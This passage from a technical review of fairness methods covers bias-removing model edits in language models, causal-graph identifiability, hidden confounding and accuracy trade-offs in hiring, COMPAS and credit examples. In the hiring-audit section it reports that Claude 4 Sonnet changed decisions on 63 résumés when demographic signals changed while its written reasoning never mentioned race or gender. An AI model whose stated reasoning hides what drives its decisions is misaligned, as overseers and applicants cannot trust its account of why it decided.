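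Knowing where a fact was located barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that the edits worked almost everywhere, with an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But when the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, location still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

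Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributed. If so, researchers can know where information travels without knowing where to intervene.

Four studies of bias address the same question, with mixed results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, examined a model that answers questions about photographs, such as whether one shows a woman in a given occupation. They measured the effect of swapping activity in six layers, then weakened each layer in turn. Weakening the layer with the second-largest swapping effect changed the bias score by only 0.003 from a starting value of 0.326. Weakening another layer, whose swapping effect was little more than half as large, changed the score by 0.183.

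Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between a layer's effect and the benefit of weakening it. Their published values for the six layers give a correlation of about −0.2 when the effects are compared by size, but six layers are too few to establish either figure. Zhao and colleagues also warn that weakening the layers that process images may have damaged the model's vision instead of reducing its bias.

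*BiasEdit* (2025) traced stereotypes to both the lowest and the highest parts of several language models. Editing the highest parts did less damage to the models' general language ability than editing the lowest parts, a difference that tracing alone had not revealed.

Locating the bias was more useful in *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), which studied the tendency to write more positively about "us" than "them". Disrupting the 1% of connections ranked most influential reduced this bias in Llama-3 by 36%, compared with 10% for randomly chosen connections, but it also impaired the model's general language ability. After further training to reduce the bias, none of the 300 connections that had mattered most for positive statements about "us" were still among the top 300.

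Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to remove stereotypes about occupations from Gemma-2-9B without destroying its ability to recognize which groups names belong to. They switched off the internal features with the largest estimated causal effect on the model's answers. Racial stereotyping fell by 34%, with a 2% drop in name recognition, and gender stereotyping fell by 6%. The same method increased bias about education by 76%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" regardless of occupation. Switching off features that merely correlated with education instead reduced that bias by 31%.

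### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited every layer, so they did not have to choose one. They first had models screen real information technology résumés, changing the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

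In a simple setting, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference.

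Asking models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, without ever mentioning race or gender in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal activity of four models whose weights are public. At any point in the text, the activity of a layer is a long list of numbers, which they treat as a position in space. For race, the edit works as follows:

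1. Run the model on short artificial texts that signal one race or the other, and average the activity for each.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, rescale it, and set its length to 1. The result is a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model processes an application, move the activity v to that midpoint at every word and in every layer:

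v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the average activation along the race direction is 3 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants, the edit sets every applicant's activation along that direction to 2. It leaves activity at right angles to the direction unchanged. A second edit does the same along a gender direction.

The edit reduced all the measured gaps to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was whether a candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college or a mostly white one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, three of the models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates and two genders, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description.

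The 2026 audits by Gao and colleagues and in *Biases in the Blind Spot* found gaps in the same direction as the original ones, but they did not repeat the edit. An employer that rents a closed model cannot apply the edit without the developer's help. A difference inside a network also does not always affect decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals that influence hiring differed between groups even where hiring rates did not differ significantly.

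### What the edit removes

This kind of edit removes all activity along the chosen direction. The paths it affects depend on the texts used to find that direction. For example, in the small hiring model, suppose a network's internal activity consists of two numbers, group membership X and test score W, and its prediction is their sum.

If the texts differ only in group membership, the direction contains only X. Moving everyone to the midpoint sets X to 0.5, and the prediction becomes 0.5 + W, which is the trimmed predictor. It would pass any name-swap test, because changing a name does not change the score. But an employer who considers the score unfair would still face a group gap of 2.

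Now suppose the analyst finds the direction from real applications. Group 1 averages 1 point higher on the first number and 2 points higher on the second, so the direction mixes group membership with the score. If we leave out the rescaling, the edited prediction is

1.5 + 0.4X − 0.2W

The gap between the groups is now zero, but within each group, a higher test score lowers the prediction. Karvonen and Marks avoid much of this danger by using artificial texts designed to isolate the demographic signal. The choice of texts also determines which paths the edit leaves unchanged, and we cannot tell from the network's activity whether those paths are fair.

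The edit can make a fair correction impossible. Once it fixes X at the midpoint, the network can no longer identify which ratings include the interviewer's extra point for group 1, so it cannot subtract that point.

A direction also cannot separate the different meanings of a single line on a résumé. Membership of Howard University's alumni network may indicate an applicant's race, education and professional contacts. An employer might want to disregard race and count the other two. The edit removes what the model represents along the race direction, which may include some information about the applicant's education.

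## When the causal graph is wrong or the effect cannot be computed

Researchers can run a language model again with a different name on the résumé, but they can't observe how an applicant's life would have gone if the applicant had belonged to a different group. A repair that corrects people's traits therefore depends on an estimate of what those traits would have been, which takes more knowledge than diagnosing the unfairness. For example, showing that a test puts group 0 at a disadvantage requires evidence that group membership affects scores, but correcting the scores also requires deciding how many points to give each applicant.

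Suppose an analyst of the hiring model believes that group membership adds 1 point to the test score, when it really adds 2. The groups' average scores differ by 2, but the analyst attributes the other point to a confounder that nobody recorded, such as the region where applicants grew up. The analyst predicts from W − X. The analyst's equations imply that an applicant from group 0 who scored 1.4 would have scored 2.4 in group 1. W − X is 1.4 in both cases, so the analyst certifies the predictor as counterfactually fair. In fact this applicant would have scored 3.4 in group 1 and received a prediction of 2.4, so the predictor still gives group 1 an advantage of 1 point.

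An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake and overlook region when it does account for one of the two points. That analyst will subtract 2X, which gives the groups equal average predictions, but moving any applicant from group 0 to group 1 would then lower that person's prediction by a point. The records of group, score and performance can be identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from them which analyst is right.

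### One graph and one data set, but different counterfactuals

Even a complete and correct graph, with no hidden confounders, does not settle what would have happened to a particular person. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with two models of their start-up, where women outperform men by one unit and a biased executive pays men one unit more. X is 1 for men, W is performance, and salary is Y = X + W + u in both models. Only the equation for performance differs:

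First model: W = −X + e

Second model: W = e for women and −1 − e for men

Because e is normally distributed around 0, e and −e have the same distribution, so the two models have the same arrows and generate the same records. In the first, every woman earns exactly what she would have earned as a man. In the second, a woman with e = 0.5 would have earned 1 less as a man, and a woman with e = −0.5 would have earned 1 more. The first company satisfies counterfactual fairness and the second violates it for nearly everyone, but no one could use salary records to determine which company is which, however many records they had.

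A quantity is identifiable if an analyst can compute it from the available data and the assumed graph. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that when a mediator lies between the protected attribute and the outcome, neither the attribute's total effect on an individual nor its average effect among people with the same attribute and observed traits is identifiable. The obstacle is again that nobody observes the same person in both groups. Each of the two readings of counterfactual fairness depends on one of these effects.

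Average effects over broader populations are easier to identify. The direct, indirect and spurious effects are identifiable for the whole population, for one group, or for people with the same confounders, as long as the only hidden confounding is between the attribute and the recorded confounders. The analyst needs to know only which variables are confounders and which are mediators, because the arrows within each set do not affect the averages. These averages can support a finding that a pay system disadvantages women, but they do not determine what any one woman would have earned.

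The hiring model also has a counterpart that reverses everyone's rank and produces the same records if e is normal. Scores in this version are e in group 0 and 2 − e in group 1. The table compares the two versions for applicant A, who scored 1 in group 0, and applicant B, who scored 2 in group 1.

| | Original model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| A's score if A had been in group 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B's score if B had been in group 0 | 0 | 0 |
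| Most accurate counterfactually fair predictor | 1.5 + W − 2X | 1.5 |

The last row uses Zhou and colleagues' rule, which averages the predictions for both versions of a person. In the reversed model those predictions are e and 3 − e, so everyone's average is 1.5 and the employer has to ignore the test.

The reversed model is hard to believe because it implies that the best candidates in one group would have been the worst in the other, but there are less extreme alternatives. In one family of models, each person has one random term for each group, and the two terms are jointly normal with correlation r. A would have scored 2 + r on average in group 1. The original model has r = 1 and the reversed one has r = −1. Every value of r from −1 to 1 gives the same data, so the correction that A is owed could be anything from 0 to 2 points.

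An analyst can make the individual effect identifiable by assuming more. One such assumption, used in fairadapt, is monotonicity, which means that people would keep their rank in the other group. A stronger assumption is that group membership adds the same amount to everyone's score. The two groups' scores would then have the same spread, so data can refute the assumption if the spreads differ, but equal spreads don't confirm it. Kusner and colleagues ask the user to supply the full set of equations. Plečko and Bareinboim object that this could require reading decision-makers' minds or seeing a company's internal systems.

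The trimmed predictor, 0.5 + W, is one repair that avoids the problem. It has no direct effect in either version of the hiring model because it uses the observed score and doesn't require estimating what the score would have been. The problem arises when the employer considers the path through the score unfair.

### How much hidden confounding can a repair tolerate?

An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can still use sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on the confounder's strength and calculates the largest error it could cause. Suppose the employer is confident only that group membership adds between 1 and 2 points to the score. Subtracting 1.5X from the score leaves an error of at most 0.5 in either direction. If the employer will tolerate an error of only 0.1, it also has to cut the weight on the score and predict from 0.2(W − 1.5X), which loses most of the information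 in the test.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this idea to predictions of law students' first-year grades. They began with a causal model in which race affects college grades and admission test scores, and grades affect test scores. They trained a predictor on the residuals of each student's grades and scores. If the causal model is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

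They then assumed that an unrecorded factor made the two residuals correlate. They fixed the correlation at a chosen value, refitted the causal model, and used it to generate each student's record under a different race. They fed these records to the original predictor to see how much its supposedly fair predictions would change. A second experiment, on a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, had three mediators and therefore several correlations to set, so they used an optimizer to search for the most damaging combination.

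In both data sets, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, leveled off, then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise in the law school data comes from a slight error in the form of the model. Their comparison does not establish their conclusion that the fair predictor remained fairer than two ordinary ones even with heavy confounding, because they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's output, not by how much their predictions changed with a student's race.

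Their test also leaves out confounding between group membership and the score, which misled the analyst in the hiring model. Correlated residuals can be much less harmful, and in a linear model fitted by least squares they do no harm. An analyst who overestimates the influence of grades on test scores, for example, will underestimate the direct influence of race by a matching amount, and the two errors cancel in the residual.

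Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, study the more dangerous kind of hidden confounding, where hidden confounders link the protected attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. They limit the strength of this confounding with a number Γ, where 1 means there is none. If the groups are equally large and Γ is 2, a hidden trait such as poor housing can be at most a third more or less common among a group's actual members than it would be if everyone belonged to that group.

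For a given Γ, Schröder and colleagues derive the tightest possible range for each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They then train a neural network to minimize prediction error while keeping the worst value in each range within a limit the user sets. The table shows the ranges in one of their simulations with hidden confounding, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
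|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Constraint that allows for it | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from having any constraint at all. Allowing for hidden confounding lowered the direct effect by a further 0.05, but the second model's direct effect varied by about that much from run to run.

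Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. An unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while their constrained model predicted sentences of similar length for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the result cannot show whether the constraint removes the right amount of unfairness. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, which the user has to judge from outside knowledge.

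### How wide are the bounds in practice?

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) present a program that finds a causal graph using the data and some background knowledge. It then samples thousands of fully specified models that fit both the graph and the records, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting effects. The user does not have to supply a limit like Γ. The search is possible because, as they prove, a limited number of states is enough to represent a hidden variable, whatever form it takes.

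They applied the program to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high risk. The table gives their ranges in percentage points. The race comparison is between African-American defendants and all others, the age comparison is between people over 30 and younger people, and the sex comparison is between men and women. The direct effect is calculated in the opposite direction to the others and is subtracted, as in Zhang and Bareinboim's formula.

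| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

These figures come from the paper's summary of results, where the range for the spurious effect of age is 58 points wide. The same range is 42 points wide in the paper's discussion of age.

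The range for race is only 4 points wide, but this precision comes from the graph, which has no path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the whole 25-point gap. On this graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Rho and colleagues still consider the gap unfair, because the program could be inferring something like a defendant's zip code. Nabi and Shpitser had reached a very different diagnosis with a graph that included a direct path from race to the score and another through prior convictions.

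An auditor can detect the direct effect of age but cannot estimate it precisely enough to remove it. The whole range for the effect lies on one side of zero, so the auditor could reasonably conclude that younger defendants receive high scores more often because of their age. But a court that wanted to remove this influence would not know whether to take away 3 points or 45.

### Discovered graphs disagree

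Most repairs that recompute people's traits need a causal graph. FairPFN does not, but it relies instead on assumptions built into its training data. Discovery algorithms try to recover a graph from data, either by looking for variables that become independent once others are held fixed or by searching for the graph that fits best. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran four of these algorithms on COMPAS records of race, sex, age, prior offenses and violent reoffending. Two of them, PC and FCI, drew an arrow from race to reoffending. The other two, GES and SBCN, did not, so an analyst who relied on either would find no direct effect of race on reoffending.

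Depending on the graph, the total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points. Some algorithms don't determine the direction of every arrow, so Binkytė and colleagues tried every direction the data allowed. In the graph produced by the PC algorithm, the indirect effect through age and sex was 9.6 points against non-white defendants if race influenced both. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed this to 6.4 points in their favor. A repair based on the wrong graph would therefore adjust for the indirect effect in the wrong direction.

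Common sense can rule out some of these graphs, since race does not cause anyone's age or sex. Treating age and sex as confounders gives the lowest total effect, 5.0 points. Only FCI's graph allows this, so using background knowledge to choose a graph means rejecting the graphs from PC and GES.

The same algorithm can also give different results on the same dataset. On the Adult data, Binkytė and colleagues found an arrow from sex to income with SBCN but not with PC or GES. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, found one with both PC and GES on the same census records. The choice of variables and the time order that Binkytė and colleagues imposed may explain the difference. GES found no path from race to income, while FCI could fully direct only a path from marital status. Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim, labelling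 it stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. An auditor could then report that one method found no path from race, without concluding that race has no effect.

Causal discovery algorithms also do poorly when compared with an expert's graph. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tested four algorithms on records of 299 heart failure patients. The expert's graph had 27 connections, and the algorithms recovered between 6 and 10 of them. Replacing the expert's graph with the one produced by the FCI algorithm changed the estimated direct effect of gender on death from −6.9% to +3.2%. The first estimate had a standard deviation above 39%, so the change of sign means little. The replacement also turned every trait except one, a measure of how well the heart pumps, from a mediator into a confounder. This matters more,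 because anyone who accepts one type of influence and rejects the other would then repair different variables. The expert's graph is a weak standard, though, because it relies on one person's judgment and contains loops that the algorithms do not allow.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement between causal graphs to give a fairness audit a margin of error. The researchers resample the data 100 times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and audit the model with every resulting graph. In a simulation without background knowledge, this produced 327 graphs. Specifying that the protected attribute came before the other variables reduced the number of graphs to 109 and the average variance of one model's scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

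But graphs can agree and still be wrong. When Valério and colleagues forbade any arrow from the protected attribute to one of the two traits, the variance fell further, to 0.0001, and the measured discrimination fell too. An auditor who makes a mistaken assumption could therefore report little or no discrimination with a very small margin of error.

A partly known causal graph can still support a useful repair. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) tests such a repair in simulations with ten variables, using graphs learned from the data. With the repair, average unfairness was 0.084, compared with 0.264 for a predictor that used every variable and zero for one given the true graph. The results varied widely between simulations, so a user could not rely on getting the average result.

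### Can anyone switch off race or sex?

Everything so far assumes that there is a true graph to find. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejected this assumption for sex in a 2020 paper, and Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made a related argument about race. An arrow from sex to choice of department implies that the two are separate, and that one could change a person's sex while leaving the rest of the mechanism intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that being a woman in a particular society consists partly of the expectations, roles and opportunities that a graph presents as effects of sex. In the same way, having four equal sides is part of being a square rather than an effect of being one.

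The Berkeley applicant was rejected from arts and humanities but would have entered a science department as a man. The calculation behind this claim changes her sex and keeps her leaning towards science at 0.6. If she acquired that leaning through years of being treated as a girl, it is unclear what it would mean for a man to have the same leaning. More data would not help, because the objection is that there is no definite answer to what would have happened if she were a man.

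This is a greater problem for repairs than for findings of inequality. The two-point gap in test scores exists whatever view one takes of sex or race. But an employer who subtracts 2X claims to estimate what applicants would have scored without the effect of their group. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, no such score exists. The employer could still subtract 2X to compare applicants with others in their own group, but would have to defend that policy on moral grounds rather than as an estimate.

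One reply, proposed by James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is to study perceived race instead of race itself. A recruiter forms an impression of an applicant's race at a particular moment, and an experimenter can change that impression by changing the name on the application. Everything before that moment counts as background. In the hiring model, the test score is already fixed when the employer learns which group an applicant belongs to, so only the direct effect remains to be removed. This approach supports the trimmed predictor but gives no basis for correcting the score, even if the difference in scores came entirely from unequal schools.

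Another reply is to intervene on proxies, as Kilbertus and colleagues did in 2017. This approach has a wider reach because the repair can also remove a proxy's influence on other traits, as it did with home language and the written test. The employer still needs to know how large that influence is, but this is a more ordinary question than how much race affects a mark, and a language course could help the employer measure it. The repair does not remove any influence that bypasses the listed proxies.

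A signal such as a name can suggest class or schooling as well as race. An experiment measures only their combined effect, so an employer who wanted to remove the racial part alone would not know how much to subtract.

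## What repairs cost in accuracy and welfare

An employer with a trustworthy causal graph may still hesitate to repair its model if the repair would lead it to hire people who do the job less well. Plečko and Bareinboim measure the excess loss, which is the increase in prediction error caused by a fairness constraint. They also divide this loss among the causal paths, so an employer can see how much accuracy it loses by removing each path's effect.

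### Dividing the loss among the paths

The method starts with the most accurate predictor, removes one effect at a time, and records how much the error rises at each step. Effects not yet removed must keep their true size. The hiring model has two effects, so the method needs four predictors, which are linear here.

| Effects removed | Predictor | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | X + W | 1 |
| Direct | 0.5 + W | 1.25 |
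| Indirect | 1 + X | 3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 4.25 |

The total excess loss from removing both effects is 3.25. If the employer removes the direct effect first, that step adds 0.25 and removing the indirect effect then adds 3. In the opposite order, removing the indirect effect adds 2 and removing the direct effect adds 1.25.

The order matters because the error is squared. Removing the direct effect alone puts each group's average prediction off by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. Removing both effects puts it off by 1.5, which adds 2.25. The remaining 1 point of the total comes from ignoring the test score, which also reveals differences between people in the same group.

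Plečko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders of removal, which assigns 0.75 to the direct effect and 2.5 to the indirect effect. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss. Adding a spurious effect gives six orders to average and eight predictors to train, and each further path doubles the number of predictors. The average is useful for describing a full repair, but an employer who objects only to the direct effect will lose 0.25 rather than 0.75, because it removes only that effect.

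These figures come directly from the equations of the hiring model. Plečko and Bareinboim's published formula for such a model gives a total of 4.5, because their predictors have no constant term and their algebra includes one term at half its correct size.

The loss of accuracy also depends on what kind of predictor the employer allows. Suppose a predictor gives 1.5 + W for group 0 and 1.5 for everyone in group 1. Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect effect by changing the score while treating everyone as a member of group 1, and this predictor ignores the score for that group. By their definition it therefore has no direct or indirect effect, yet its error is 3.75 instead of 4.25. It achieves the lower error by using the test for only one group, which few people would call fair.

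Paths can be compared by dividing the reduction in the group gap by the excess loss from removing each path's effect. In the hiring model, removing the direct effect reduces the gap by 1 and adds an average loss of 0.75, a ratio of 1.33. Removing the indirect effect reduces the gap by 2 and adds an average loss of 2.5, a ratio of 0.8. Removing the direct effect therefore adds less loss for each point of the gap. But this comparison assumes that any reduction in the gap is a benefit. An employer who considers the score a fair basis for hiring has no reason to remove its influence, however little loss that would add.

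### The cost on real records

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to census records of government employees, training small neural networks to predict the logarithm of salary. None of the constraints improved accuracy. Removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect narrowed the pay gap the most relative to the accuracy lost. In their scenario, the government's analysts decide to remove only the direct effect.

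For two other data sets, they measured accuracy by the AUC. For a model that predicts reoffending, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

On the COMPAS records, removing the indirect effect of race lowered the AUC by about 0.12 and narrowed the racial gap in predictions by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect lowered the AUC by about 0.06 and narrowed the gap by 3 points. Removing the direct effect had a negligible effect on the AUC. Because removing the spurious effect narrows the gap slightly more per unit of AUC lost, the analysts in this example propose removing the spurious and direct effects and keeping the indirect one. The indirect effect runs through juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. Someone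 who thinks biased policing produced those records would object to that path most of all, despite the accuracy lost by removing it.

The third data set concerns customers who may default on a credit payment, with sex as the protected attribute. The direct and spurious effects were already close to zero, so removing them had no measurable downside. Removing the indirect effect lowered the AUC by about 0.05 and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The bank's analysts keep the unconstrained model because they consider the mediators, which include financial history, a legitimate basis for the prediction.

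Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal perspective, fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension". Part of this is true by definition. If accuracy means agreement with recorded outcomes, the best predictor under a constraint can't be more accurate than the best predictor without one. Experiments are needed to measure the difference in accuracy, and in the credit data it was too small to detect for two of the three effects.

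Other researchers have reported little or no trade-off. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that many of them studied criteria such as equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. A perfect predictor usually violates a causal constraint if the protected attribute influences the outcomes themselves. In the hiring model, a perfect predictor of performance would reproduce the whole 3-point gap.

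### The least that counterfactual fairness can cost

Counterfactual fairness permits effects to cancel, so it can cost less than removing each effect separately. Zhou and colleagues derived a formula for the smallest possible excess loss under squared error:

minimum excess loss = Var(X) × E[D²]

D is the difference between a person's expected outcomes in the two groups. In the hiring model, a person with random term e has an expected performance of e in group 0 and 3 + e in group 1, so D is always 3. The variance of X is 0.25 when the groups are the same size. The minimum loss is therefore 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which equals the loss of the adjusted predictor, 1.5 + W − 2X. The constant predictor loses 3.25 because it also does not use the information in the score about individuals.

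For yes-or-no outcomes, the minimum loss of accuracy is the amount of information that group membership gives about the outcome once the person's random terms are known. In both cases, counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy if group membership would help predict the outcome of someone whose other characteristics were fully known.

The loss of accuracy is smaller when one group is small. If 80% of applicants belonged to group 0, Var(X) would be 0.16 and the minimum loss would be 1.44. But the best fair predictor would raise every prediction in group 0 by only 0.6 while lowering every prediction in group 1 by 2.4. A company could truthfully report a small overall loss of accuracy even though its predictions for the smaller group had become much worse.

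Data alone do not determine this minimum. In the version of the hiring model that reverses everyone's rank, the records are the same, but D is 3 − 2e and the minimum rises to 3.25. An employer who can't tell which version is true doesn't know how large the loss from counterfactual fairness will be.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives another explicit formula for the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor of a numerical outcome. It assumes that predictions are bounded and continuously distributed, and also considers a relaxed form of the fairness constraint.

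### Accuracy on repaired outcomes

Leininger and colleagues reject this way of measuring these costs. They argue that if discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes, a model whose predictions match them gets credit for reproducing the discrimination. They propose measuring accuracy against repaired outcomes, which are estimates of the outcomes people would have had without the unfair paths.

In the hiring model, suppose the employer considers both paths unfair and sets the baseline halfway between the groups. It adds 1.5 to the performance of everyone in group 0 and subtracts 1.5 from that of everyone in group 1. The repaired outcome is 1.5 + e + u. The table compares the five predictors on the original and repaired outcomes, using the applicants' actual scores as inputs.

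| Predictor | Formula | Error on actual outcomes | Error on repaired outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | X + W | 1 | 3.25 |
| Refitted | 0.25 + 1.25W | 1.125 | 2.625 |
| Trimmed | 0.5 + W | 1.25 | 2 |
| Adjusted | 1.5 + W − 2X | 3.25 | 1 |
| Constant | 1.5 | 4.25 | 2 |

Measuring accuracy against repaired outcomes reverses the ranking of the full and adjusted predictors. Even giving everyone the same prediction is then more accurate than using the full predictor. The two research groups' calculations can therefore both be correct, because they compare the same predictions with different outcomes.

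Leininger and colleagues demonstrated the reversal in 25 simulations of credit applications. Each simulation produced one data set in which the protected attribute influenced people's finances and their risk of default, and another in which it did not. They trained models on the biased data with a penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions, raising the penalty in ten steps. As the gap narrowed, the models' AUC fell on biased test data but rose on fair test data. It also rose on biased test data repaired with fairadapt or warping.

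They then trained ordinary models without a penalty on the simulated data and the Wisconsin mortgage applications, and tested each model on the same kind of data it was trained on. In the table, the parity score is 1 minus the gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions.

| Data used for training and testing | Parity, simulations | AUC, simulations | Parity, Wisconsin | AUC, Wisconsin |
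|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.809 | 0.716 |
| True fair world | 0.987 | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| Repaired with fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.712 |
| Repaired with warping | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.994 | 0.713 |

In the Wisconsin comparison, the first model predicts decisions that lenders made, while the other two predict decisions that a program constructed. The AUC differences of 0.003 and 0.004 therefore don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making decisions fairer. Leininger and colleagues warn against treating the higher AUC for the original data as an advantage of that data.

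A different comparison comes closer to measuring the loss of accuracy. When they tested the penalized models on the original Wisconsin records, closing the gap lowered the AUC only slightly. They attribute this to the small share of Black applicants, 5.2%. Zhou and colleagues' formula is consistent with this explanation, since an attribute shared by 5.2% of people has about a fifth of the variance of one shared by half. The formula also suggests that the average may hide larger changes in the predictions for Black applicants.

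In the repaired Wisconsin data, the groups also had nearly equal rates of false positives and false negatives, and favorable predictions were about equally reliable for both. These criteria generally conflict when the groups' outcomes differ on average, and the repair removes that difference. Leininger and colleagues present the result as another trade-off resolved, but because it follows from the repair, it is not further evidence that the repair was right.

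### Can repaired outcomes validate a repair?

Leininger and colleagues use the rising AUC to test the repair. They conclude that the repair has approximated the fair world if models with a smaller gap have a higher AUC on the repaired data. They could check this conclusion against the true fair world in the simulations, but not for the mortgage data.

The test can't show that the repair removed the right amount. Models with smaller gaps tend to do better on any data in which the groups have equal outcomes, whether or not the original difference was unfair. Suppose 2 of the 3 points in the performance gap came from something the employer accepts as legitimate. If the employer mistakenly removed all 3, the adjusted predictor would still be the most accurate on the altered records.

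High accuracy on repaired data is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the alteration was regular enough for a model to learn. If the employer subtracted 10 points instead of 3 from group 1's performance, the altered outcome would be W − 9X + u. A model trained on those records would learn W − 9X and have the same error of 1 as before.

Whether lower accuracy counts against a repair depends on what the recorded outcome measures. In the Wisconsin data, the outcome is whether the lender approved the application. If lenders discriminated, the repair is meant to disagree with some of their decisions, so that disagreement should not count against it. If the outcome were repayment, lower accuracy would count against the repair, because defaults cost the bank money.

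The hiring model could describe either biased ratings or a real difference in performance. Suppose "performance" is a rating and supervisors overrate everyone in group 1 by 3 points. The groups then perform equally well, and the adjusted predictor ranks applicants by their expected performance. But if unequal schooling and working conditions actually lower group 0's performance, an employer who uses the adjusted predictor gets less work done. There may be good reasons to accept that loss, but changing the test data does not remove it.

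### When the trade-off disappears

There are cases in which a fair predictor is also the most accurate one for people outside the training data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, looked for conditions under which this is guaranteed. They consider a model that learns from biased records but will be used on a population without that bias, and they examine three sources of bias:

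- Selection on predictors: people enter the records because of their traits and their group. A bank's data, for example, may cover only customers with certain finances, and the mix may differ by race.
- Selection on the outcome: people enter the records partly because of the outcome itself. Patients with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are wealthier patients.
- Measurement error: the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group, as when police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution.

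They prove that, in the first case, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased records is also the most accurate of all predictors on the unbiased population. In the second case, this holds if the outcome is equally common in the records and the population. There is no such guarantee for measurement error, because the result depends on how the errors arose.

The theorem also requires the association between the protected attribute and the outcome to be "purely spurious", so that changing someone's group would not change their outcome. The hiring model fails this condition because group membership affects performance. Anthis and Veitch therefore show that the trade-off is sometimes an artifact of the data, but not that it disappears where past or present disadvantage has changed people's actual outcomes.

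One experiment tested the theory on the Adult data with an invented protected attribute. It introduced each bias artificially, then compared an ordinary model with a fair one, which averaged its predictions for the two values of the attribute. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the last column showing the results for a model trained directly on the unbiased data.

| Source of bias | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Fair, unbiased data | Trained on unbiased data |
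|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on predictors | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Measurement error | 82.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 86.7 |

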